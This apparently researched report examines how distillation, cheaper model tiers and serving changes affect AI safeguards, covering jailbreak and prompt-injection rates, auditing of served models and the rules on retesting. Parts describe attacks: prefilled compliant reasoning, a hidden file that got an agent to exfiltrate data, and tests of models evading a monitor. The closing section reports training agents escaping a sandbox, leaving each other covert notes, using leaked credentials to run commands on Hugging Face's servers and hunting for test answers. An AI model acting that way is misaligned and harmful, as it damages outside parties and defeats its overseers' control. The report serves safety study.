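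Budathoki and colleagues tested this on three pairs of open models. The teachers had 7 to 9 billion weights, the students had 2 or 3 billion, and all had already had safety training. The training data came from a standard set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. The researchers distilled two versions of each student, one in the chat format, where special markers show whose turn it is, and one on the same text without the markers. They then sent harmful requests to every student in the chat format, as a real product would. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer on two of the four tests.

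| Student | Test | Before distillation | Distilled without markers | Distilled with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

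Every student model became less safe when the training text included the markers. When the text left them out, Qwen's safety hardly changed, but Llama still answered more than twice as many HarmBench requests as it had before this training.

The students also learned less when trained without the chat markers, the safer format. Gemma's score for how closely its answers match reference answers rose 7.8 points with the markers and 1.3 without. Training without markers may be safer simply because it left the model's behaviour in chats mostly unchanged. When Budathoki and colleagues sent SORRY-Bench requests without the markers, the Gemma student trained without them answered 41.0%, up from 19.9% before distillation. The protection therefore depends on every request arriving in the chat format. A company can ensure that for a model it serves itself, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

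Mixing the formats was a poor compromise. With markers in half the examples, Gemma got 93% of the gain in answer quality but still gave 65% of the extra harmful answers on SORRY-Bench.

The teacher may not be the main cause of the damage. When the researchers trained the students in the chat format on the same data without a teacher, Qwen answered 31.9% of HarmBench requests and Gemma answered 53.2% of SORRY-Bench requests, both slightly more than after distillation. The teacher did matter for Llama, which answered 22.5% of HarmBench requests without one and 39.8% with one. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate stayed at 17 or 18% when only the teacher or only the student used the chat format's markers. The paper names the student's format as the main cause, but these figures suggest that the harm comes mostly from using the markers for both teacher and student.

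The researchers also measured the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In all three students, it shifted a good deal after training with markers and very little after training without them. But the Llama student trained without markers still stopped refusing many harmful requests. Kadadekar's compressed models had shown the same problem, so measuring this direction is not a safe substitute for testing the model with harmful requests.

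### Training on safe answers

One possible remedy is to add refusals to the training data. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried an extreme version, training three open student models only on a teacher's replies to prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers. The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, replied to about 28,000 such prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages that the training data didn't cover. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

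| Student | Before distillation | Trained on all of o1-mini's replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts. Repeated training runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's could be due to chance. The rate also rose in larger models, by 6.8 percentage points in a Gemma model with 12 billion weights but by less than a point in a Qwen model with 14 billion.

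The mix of replies explains part of the result. A model classified 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, such as careful answers about controversial history or a role-play that could turn unsafe. A boundary answer is safe because the teacher stopped in the right place. The student trains on long, helpful replies to dangerous-looking prompts and may learn to give them without learning where to stop.

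When Zhang and colleagues kept only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than before distillation, though Gemma was still less safe. The smaller dataset may have helped by reducing forgetting, but less training alone couldn't have made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start. The distilled models may also have begun to refuse more harmless questions, which the test couldn't detect because it used only harmful prompts. They also became worse at mathematics, with Llama's accuracy on school-level problems falling from 70% to 61%.

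Teaching the student the reasons for refusing doesn't fully solve the problem either. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, gave reasoning models the relevant safety policies, had them reason about each prompt before answering, and trained smaller models on the results. Across seven teachers and six students, a larger or safer teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student. The students' unsafe answers stayed close to what the same models would have produced before distillation, so the old behaviour evidently survived the training.

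Many of these failures were inconsistent. When a student answered the same harmful prompt eight times, often more than half of the answers were safe. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore generated eight answers and kept the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. This cut successful attacks by 28 to 35% on three tests, with some loss of general ability. But generating eight answers costs about eight times as much as generating one, even before the comparison, so a student that costs an eighth as much as the model it replaces would save nothing. A student that is 40 times cheaper would still save about 80%. A lab could also limit the cost by generating the extra answers only for requests that a probe had flagged.

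Developers can instead repair a model during training, which they pay for only once. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) distilled models to judge when differences between demographic groups matter, as they do for some diseases. The student models became more accurate, but some of their explanations became more harmful. The researchers found those explanations by comparing each student with its version from before distillation, had the teacher model write safer ones, and trained the student again. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then had 73% fewer explanations that had become more harmful, and it kept its gain in accuracy.

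### Distilled reasoning models

The Chinese company DeepSeek made some of the best-known distilled models by training existing Llama and Qwen models on the written reasoning of R1, its large reasoning model. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models and found that DeepSeek's distilled ones were generally less safe than the models they started from. Safety fell most in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. When the researchers ended each harmful request with text imitating the start of a chain of reasoning that complies with it, the original model produced something harmful for 7.9% of the requests and the distilled version for 58.6%.

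A small part of that rise may come from how Li and colleagues counted unsafe responses. They counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful, so a model that writes out its reasoning has more chances to fail. In four other reasoning models, counting the reasoning as well as the answer raised the average unsafe rate from 10.8% to 16.3%, which is too small an increase to explain a rise of 50 points.

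Other distilled models did better. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen3-8B produced harmful material in 9.0% of cases under a stronger form of the same attack, compared with 16.1% for the original model. Some others started from Qwen versions without instruction training, so distillation probably had little refusal behavior to remove.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights with ordinary instruction-tuned models on several protections other than refusing harmful requests. The table gives the averages for the distilled models, in percent.

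| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked personal data when the prompt included examples of leaking | 96.5 | 49.7 | Better |
| Leaked personal data when the prompt included examples of refusing | 22.4 | 5.1 | Better |
| Stereotyped replies to neutral prompts | 4.9 | 10.5 | Worse |
| Correct answers to short ethics questions | 59.1 | 52.5 | Worse |
| Refused those ethics questions | 0.5 | 32.0 | Worse |
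| Toxicity score with neutral prompts | 17.7 | 20.3 | Slightly worse |
| Declined questions about events after its training | 24.5 | 8.2 | Worse |

The gain in privacy and the refusals of ethics questions may have the same cause, since the distilled models declined more often in both tests. But the share of prompts they resisted in a separate harmful set fell from 80% to 20%, so they hadn't become more cautious in general. A lab that tested only how the models handled personal data would have thought distillation made them safer.

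Other ways of teaching a model to reason were no safer. Fine-tuning on written reasoning raised the toxicity score to 41.9, and reinforcement learning raised it to 31.4. Some of the differences Kini and colleagues found may also come from the choice of baseline, because a distilled model that DeepSeek built without instruction training may never have refused requests the way the instruction-tuned version did.

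Li and colleagues found no general link between model size and safety across the 32 models they tested. In several families, including Llama and Qwen, the larger models tended to be easier to attack. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was the safest model tested, ahead of a model from the same family six times its size.

### How the labs' small models compare

Academic researchers often test a student model straight after distillation, while a lab can repeat the safety training until the student passes. The labs' own tests are therefore better evidence about the small models people use. Anthropic tested its models as agents without their usual filters. One test ran 61 prohibited coding requests, such as writing malware, ten times each. Another used 112 harmful tasks on a computer, such as collecting people's data without permission.

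| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku refused slightly more often than Opus in both tests, but the gap in coding was only about 2 of the 61 requests. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, did a little better than the rest. Haiku also behaved appropriately throughout 99% of long conversations in which a simulated user pressed it to break Anthropic's rules on elections, the best result of any recent model in that test.

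The previous small model, Haiku 4.5, refused only 66.6% of the coding requests and 58.9% of the computer tasks. It was also less willing to help with permitted security work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model costs customers about 75% less to run. So the third premise fails in this case for harmful requests, because the cheaper model protects against them better than the one it replaced and about as well as the flagship.

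Haiku 5.5 is much less vulnerable to prompt injection than the earlier Haiku 4.5, but more vulnerable than the larger Opus 5.5. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file in the hope that an agent will follow them. On a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5.

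Haiku 5.5's vulnerability to attack depends on the task. Attackers succeeded in 0.2% of coding cases and 4.0% of cases involving other software tools, but in 24.4% of cases where the model operated a computer through its screen. In a separate test, an automated attacker succeeded in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts against Haiku, similar to the rate for Anthropic's best models. But Gray Swan had trained that attacker against earlier Claude models, and one trained against Haiku 5.5 might do better.

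A model's price tier can matter little to how well it resists attack. Li and colleagues attacked Gemini 3 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, both of which Google has since replaced, by writing the start of a compliant reply for the model to continue. Without the attack, both models gave harmful responses to fewer than 2% of requests on a standard test. With it, the rates were 76% for Pro and 84% for Flash in the paper's table, although the paper's text gives the higher figure for Pro. OpenAI's much older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini gave harmful responses to only 1.2% of requests under the same attack, though OpenAI's interface may partly explain the low rate.

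### Which safeguards each tier gets

Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. All three therefore have automated filters against requests for such help. Opus 5.5 also has broader limits on biology research that could be used for good or harm, while Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have the narrower safeguards that Anthropic used for an earlier flagship, Opus 5.

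Anthropic gave Haiku these filters even though such checks add proportionally more to the cost of a cheap model. It spent less on measuring Haiku's abilities. For chemical and biological weapons, it ran only automated tests, while its tests of frontier models also involve human experts and participants.

OpenAI has also extended its stricter safeguards to a faster model. According to the *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card*, this is the first Instant model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. A higher tier can use the same model as a lower one. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is GPT-5.5 with more computing for each answer, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI generally uses the same safety results for both, but tests Pro separately when it judges that the extra computing could change the risk.

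### When a weaker model needs less protection

A lab can defend lighter safeguards on a small model by pointing out that the model can do less harm. The expected harm from an attack is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the damage it does if it succeeds. Suppose a flagship model lets through 1 attack in 100 and each success does 10 units of damage, while a small model lets through 5 in 100 and each does 1 unit. A hundred attacks would then cause, on average, 10 units of damage with the flagship and 5 with the small model, even though attacks on the small model succeed five times as often.

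Anthropic used this reasoning for Sonnet 5, which was much less capable of cyberattacks than Mythos 5. It gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were both more capable. This leaves some safety margin, because those safeguards had already seemed sufficient for more dangerous models.

Some harms that no user asks for also depend on how capable the model is. Anthropic tested whether its models could carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without alerting a monitor. When the monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test and Haiku 5.5 only 6%. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of the attempts it made.

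The argument works only if the lab knows how capable the small model is of causing the particular harm. Anthropic concluded that Haiku 5.5 couldn't help much in developing new biological weapons, because more capable models hadn't reached that threshold either. This inference is reasonable if the larger models are better at every relevant task, but they may not be. Haiku did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about RNA sequences. But it struggled to turn its predictions into designs, so Anthropic's conclusion probably stands.

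The decision is less clear-cut for Sonnet 5.5. It scored 167.9 on Anthropic's general index of ability, against 169.1 for Opus 5.5, and did about as well as Opus on three automated tests related to known weapons. Anthropic gave it narrower biology safeguards because it judged Sonnet much weaker at developing new weapons, based partly on long, open-ended research tasks. A user whose question Opus declines can ask Sonnet instead, at half the price. If the gap in ability is smaller than Anthropic thinks, the narrower safeguards have reduced the margin of safety.

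A small model can also be dangerous even when it is far behind the flagship. In October 2025, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic saw only limited weapons risks in Haiku 4.5 and called it the company's safest model by one measure of misaligned behaviour. A year later, Anthropic placed its successor, Haiku 5.5, above the threshold for help with known weapons. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Haiku 5.5 had also become better at finding software vulnerabilities. A lab that exempted its small models from a safeguard because the flagship was stronger would have to reconsider the exemption with every release.

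Low prices weaken the argument for harms that depend on volume, such as scams and harassment. With the same budget, an attacker can buy 40 times as many tokens from Haiku 5.5 as from Opus 5.5. In the example above, 40 times as many attacks on the small model would do 200 units of damage, compared with 10 for the flagship. Attackers can also divide a task, asking the flagship for everything it will provide and the less protected model for the rest. They then get more help than the small model could give on its own.

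### Cheap agents with private data

The argument fails most clearly when the damage depends on what a model can access. An agent needs little skill to forward an email or upload a file. A small model with access to a company's customer records can leak them as thoroughly as a large one.

VentureBeat described a prompt injection attack on Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files on a user's computer. In a scenario from the security firm PromptArmor, a user gives the agent a folder of confidential documents in which an attacker has planted a file with hidden instructions. The instructions got the agent to send private data out through an Anthropic address that its restrictions allowed. The attack worked with Haiku, a weaker model, and also with Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

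Newer models resist such attacks better, but the gap between tiers matters because an attacker needs only one success. If someone made 15 attempts against each of 20 agents and the results were independent, the chance of hijacking at least one agent, at the rates in Anthropic's tests, would be 77% with Haiku 5.5 and 18% with Opus 5.5. Anthropic's product safeguards should lower both figures.

Developers are likely to use small models in this position. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for browser use and as a subagent, which carries out parts of a job for a larger model. Much of that work is reading material from strangers, and Haiku was easiest to hijack when it operated a computer through the screen.

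Routing creates a similar weakness. Suppose a company sends 70% of its requests to Haiku and the rest to Opus. If all requests use the same number of tokens, its bill falls by 68%. If attacks followed the same split, the success rate for prompt injection would be 5.3%, compared with 1.0% for Opus alone. An attacker who learned which requests the router sends to Haiku could direct every attempt there and raise the rate to 7.1%. The company could avoid much of this risk by routing according to what the agent can access as well as how hard the task is, so that Haiku summarises public web pages and Opus handles customer records. But Opus would still have to treat Haiku's summaries as untrusted, because they could contain hidden instructions from those pages.

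## Whether the model served is the model that was tested

A lab could test a model, compress it or loosen its filters a month later, and keep selling it under the same name. Outsiders can sometimes detect such a change, especially if they have a copy of the original weights for comparison. It is much harder to tell whether the change made the service less safe, and some safeguards can't be detected from the model's answers.

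### Checkpoint, configuration and product

Developers test a checkpoint, the weights they saved at one point in training. To serve it, they must choose how many bits to use for each weight, how to store the working memory, how long the model should reason and which filters to run. These choices, with the chips and software, make up the served configuration. A product such as ChatGPT or Claude Code then adds tools, default settings and a system prompt (standing instructions for the model). It may also send different users to different models.

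Strictly, a test result holds only for the exact setup that was tested. Anthropic's refusal rates for Haiku 5.5, for example, come from tests without the usual filters, so they describe the weights and not the system customers use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave the independent evaluator METR access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without safeguards. METR (2026) worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its public summary. METR reached both versions through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets programs send requests to a model, so it had to trust OpenAI about what was running. A test also can't show what customers will get months later.

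A provider can save computing in several ways without renaming the model.

| Change | What the provider saves | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits for the weights or working memory | Memory and chip time | Slightly different answers, given a reference copy |
| Less reasoning by default | Output tokens | Quicker answers, more mistakes on hard tasks |
| A cheaper model for some requests | Chip time | A few uncharacteristic answers |
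| Discarding earlier text or reasoning | Input tokens | Forgetfulness in long sessions |
| A higher threshold for passing requests to a costlier check | Second-stage checks | Nothing, except with borderline harmful requests |
| Less review of past conversations | Monitoring and wages | Nothing |

Providers announce some of these changes. When OpenAI brought "GPT-6" to ChatGPT in October 2026, subscribers to the more expensive plans got GPT-6 Sol, while free users and Go subscribers got GPT-6 Luna, whose tokens cost a twentieth as much. Later that month, OpenAI changed a default setting for some subscribers from GPT-6.1 Sol with light reasoning to GPT-6.1 Terra with medium reasoning, and made GPT-6 Pro faster without renaming it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record these changes, but the October entries don't list precision or filter settings.

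Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. Developers who request "chat-latest" get whichever model OpenAI currently assigns to it, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 without renaming it, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*.

Other savings shouldn't affect the model's answers. OpenAI greatly reduced its serving costs by spreading requests better across its chips, and had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite its kernels, the code that carries out the model's arithmetic. However, mistakes in this kind of software can make a model worse.

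### Faults and deliberate savings

In August and September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report, traced the complaints to bugs. One affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4 and worsened in the last week of that period. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 from late August. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic later described three faults in all: it had sent some requests to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ (2025) noted that Anthropic was running Claude on three hardware platforms, which made such faults harder to avoid.

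Anthropic denied that it had been saving on computing: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This promise deserves some weight because it is specific and an insider could expose it if it were false. But it covers only model quality, so a company could keep it while raising a filter's threshold or reviewing fewer conversations.

The episode also showed that a lab can serve a worse version of its model for a month before it finds out why. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the faults, even though customers were complaining. A fault that made the model refuse less could take longer to notice, because few customers would complain about it.

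OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several small problems and no single large one. Some older chips performed slightly worse, so the team removed them. A bug in how the system chose tokens had made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also removed more than 60 software switches to reduce the number of possible causes, which suggests how many versions of a service can run under one name.

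In an online discussion, an OpenAI employee gave an assurance much like Anthropic's, saying that the company doesn't use quantization or routing to alter a fixed model in the API after release. ChatGPT and Codex can change, including in how long the model thinks by default.

Anthropic made such a change to Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three causes of a new round of complaints:

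- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It restored the old default on April 7.
- From March 26, Claude Code was meant to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after an hour. A bug made it discard reasoning at every later turn, until a fix on April 10.
- On April 16, a new instruction limited the length of the model's messages. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

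The bug was a mistake, but Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, after its own tests had shown that this made the model slightly less capable. The company said it wanted to reduce long delays and use up less of users' usage limits. The change would also have saved Anthropic money, whether or not that was a motive. Anthropic explained the change inside the product and let users switch back, but most kept the default.

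Anthropic says in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models and that the API was unaffected. Both statements can be true because the weights didn't change, but a product decision still gave Claude Code users less capable answers for five weeks. The account covers programming quality and includes no refusal rates, so it is evidence that labs make such trade-offs but not that this one weakened a safeguard.

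### Comparing a service with a reference copy

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two copies of one model will answer the same prompt differently. Over many attempts, though, each kind of answer will appear about as often from one copy as from the other. An auditor can therefore collect answers from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

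Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 25 prompts and about ten answers to each from either side. They measured the distance between the two collections as

distance = A + B − 2C

where A is the average share of positions at which two reference answers have the same token, B is the same average for two answers from the service, and C is the average for one answer from each. They compared only answers to the same prompt. If A is 0.30, B is 0.34 and C is 0.26, the distance is 0.12. With identical models, the three averages differ only by chance and the distance is close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance can produce, the auditor repeatedly measures it between two samples from the reference copy.

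Gao and colleagues first tried this on models that they had compressed or watermarked themselves. The median detection rate was 77.4%, with false alarms held to 5%. They then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit original. They flagged 11 of the 31. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any alteration that would change the answers. The answers from one company's version of an 8-billion-weight Llama differed from the original's about as much as those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

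Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of Together's services passed. Together was also one of the two companies that disclosed changes, and the change it disclosed was quantization. If the services tested were quantized, a compressed model can pass the test.

A failure doesn't show that a service is less safe either. The cause could be compression, a hidden system prompt or a wrongly implemented setting, and a system prompt might make the model more cautious. A test on ordinary prompts could also miss a change in refusals. The auditors' prompts asked for Wikipedia passages, program code and help with ordinary instructions, and one of Kaya's altered models predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original even though its response to jailbreaks had already changed.

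An auditor could instead send harmful requests and measure how often the service refuses them. If the refusal rate fell from 90% to 80%, about 200 requests before the change and 200 after would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% with the same probability would take about 3,800 requests before and 3,800 after. A provider that bans users for such requests might close the account long before the auditor had sent that many.

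A dishonest provider could also recognise suspicious prompts as a test and send them to the model it claims to serve. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that audit prompts should look like ordinary traffic. Harmful requests are easy to pick out because the provider's filters are built to detect them, so the prompts most likely to reveal lost refusals are among the easiest for a dishonest provider to reroute.

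### When only some answers come from a cheaper model

A provider can also hide a substitution by limiting it to a fraction of requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the tactics an auditor has to expect, along with quantization and special treatment of known benchmark questions.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for partial substitution. They use a copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is, compared with what that model would normally write:

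z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together. The researchers cancel most of that shift by adjusting one setting, the temperature, which controls how varied the model's word choices are. They then count the answers with a z above 3. With long answers from the open model Qwen3.8-27B, they flag a service if more than 5 answers in 200 do. If a provider swapped a tenth of the answers, or about 20 of the 200, roughly 6 of those would need a z above 3 for the service to be flagged.

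The table shows how often they detected a cheaper or older model in place of Qwen3.8-27B for a tenth of 200 requests.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another relative | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
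| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and wrongly flagged ordinary honest services at most 6.9% of the time. But it had difficulty detecting when a service substituted the model's previous version. If that version came from the developer's platform, it was almost undetectable in long answers, with a detection rate of only 7% even when it supplied a quarter of the 400 answers. Missing such a substitution matters for safety because an older version can have much weaker refusals, as Haiku 4.5 did compared with Haiku 5.5.

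In Mei's comparison, the tests by Gao's and Zhu's teams detected none of the 10% substitutions. Gao's 77.4% is consistent with this because it was for changes that affected every answer. Mei and colleagues also adapted both tests and required them to accept a wide range of honest settings, which makes any test less sensitive.

Those honest settings include lower precision. Mei and colleagues calibrated their test on 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the advertised model as well as the original, so by design it lets most compression pass. That is reasonable for a customer worried about fraud, but it leaves out one of the changes that matter to someone worried about refusals.

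Auditors can look for compression directly. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, calculate the number of requests they need as

n = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

where ε is the share of requests that the provider answers with the compressed model, q is the chance that one such answer gives it away, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. For a very small Qwen model compressed from 16 bits to 4, their best type of prompt gave a q of 0.42. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, an auditor needs about 72 requests. Another type of prompt gave a q of only 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 0.05, and was useless. They concluded that detection depends on both the prompt and the model.

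These calculations all need a reference, and outsiders don't have the weights of Claude, GPT or Gemini. They can compare a reseller with a trusted service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes this for 16 models, including versions of Claude and GPT. They can also compare a developer's service with its own earlier answers. Neither comparison would show that the developer had compressed the model between its safety tests and its release, because the reference would also come from the compressed version.

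### Open models on other companies' servers

Price competition gives hosts of open-weight models a stronger reason to cut costs than the labs have. The hosts are also easier to audit, because anyone can download the original weights.

Mei and colleagues listed 37 services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts. Four advertised 16-bit weights, 15 advertised 8-bit and eight advertised 4-bit. The other ten didn't state a precision. A customer who chose a service by the model's name and price could get any of several versions, and even two 4-bit versions may refuse requests at very different rates.

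Their test rarely picked out the 4-bit services. It flagged each of them in under 2% of audits with short answers. With long answers, it flagged the five Gemma services in 2 to 53% of audits and never flagged the three Qwen services. Four of the Gemma services also ignored the temperature the auditors requested, which may explain some of the flags. By contrast, one Qwen service openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. How easily an auditor can detect a change is evidently a poor guide to how much the change matters for safety.

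Missing safeguards may be a bigger problem than precision. Downloaded weights include the refusals the developer trained into the model, but not the classifiers, probes and reviewers it runs alongside the model. A host has to supply these itself or do without them. In the earlier example of a model that refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, a host with no filter would let ten harmful answers through, 20 times as many as the developer's filtered service. A test of model equality can't detect this difference, because it would exist even if the host served the original weights unchanged.

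### Rules on retesting and disclosure

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring a new test when a provider changes how it serves a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must go through the code's risk process before they release a model that poses systemic risks, and again before a significant update. Under the recitals, signatories should also consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it answers.

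Deciding which updates are significant is difficult. A developer might compress a model, find that its answers are as good as before, and conclude that nothing important has changed. That conclusion would have been wrong in nine of Kadadekar's cases.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a safety report before releasing a model and update it as the risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A separate chapter on transparency requires them to update a model's documentation for new versions and keep the old documentation for ten years, according to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These records could help a regulator reconstruct what changed, but only if the developer recorded it. The code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the riskiest general-purpose models, so it is unlikely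 to cover a company that just hosts a compressed version of a smaller one.

The labs' own frameworks may miss a cost-saving change for a different reason. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies models by how capable they are of causing particular kinds of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and describes safeguards adapted to each model. A compressed version of a model would normally be no more capable than the original, so it would stay in the same category even if it had become easier to misuse. The category alone would not show that the safeguards need another test.

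OpenAI publishes some information about variation. In an earlier version of the card, it showed results at several levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. It also warned that it continually changes its models, so its figures for older ones came from recent snapshots and might differ slightly from those it had previously published. The card also has a change log. However, a reader could not learn from any of this which precision or filter threshold was in use on a given day.

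Auditors inside the companies could find out whether the model served is the model that was tested. On September 29, 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The government's AI task force later set a deadline for hiring outside auditors (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The deadline is December 31, and the control standards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

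An auditor with access to the weights could use a much stronger test than any outsider can. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) contrasts tests of distributions with checks that use a shared sampling seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. Given the seed, the auditor can run the approved version on the same prompt and see whether it makes the same choices, allowing for small numerical differences between chips. If it doesn't, the auditor could flag that particular answer without collecting hundreds of samples.

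Such a check would verify the model but not the safeguards deployed with it. An auditor would need the history of each filter's threshold, the escalation rate, and records of how many conversations the company reviewed to verify those. The auditor would also have to rerun attacks on the current system, since an unchanged threshold can protect less as attackers adapt. Until the companies settle the standards, outsiders can't know whether the auditors will look at any of this or publish what they find.

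## What labs have done when safeguards were expensive

None of the best-documented decisions clearly shows a lab weakening a deployed safeguard to save computing power. When Anthropic's first classifiers proved too expensive, the company redesigned them. In August 2026 OpenAI added monitoring that, by its own estimate, uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI did this only after its models had broken into another company's systems during tests that its monitors didn't cover. Cost may have been one reason those tests weren't monitored.

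### The gap in OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI uses AI monitors to check a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) for signs of cheating or rule-breaking. Before July 2026, it ran them on most use of coding agents by its staff and on many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for success. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it had considered these workloads the riskiest because they could combine advanced models with access to tools and networks. It had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools.

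One test without this monitoring was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack flawed software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. The agents could still fetch software through an internal package service, which did have internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what followed:

- In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in the package service and found a way to reach the internet through it.
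- On July 4, heavy use by agents crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed one of the routes they had exploited and resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- By July 8, agents were online again and had a new message board.
- On July 10, an agent found 14 publicly exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The next day, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.
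- On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents. A day later they connected the activity with a breach that Hugging Face had already disclosed.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

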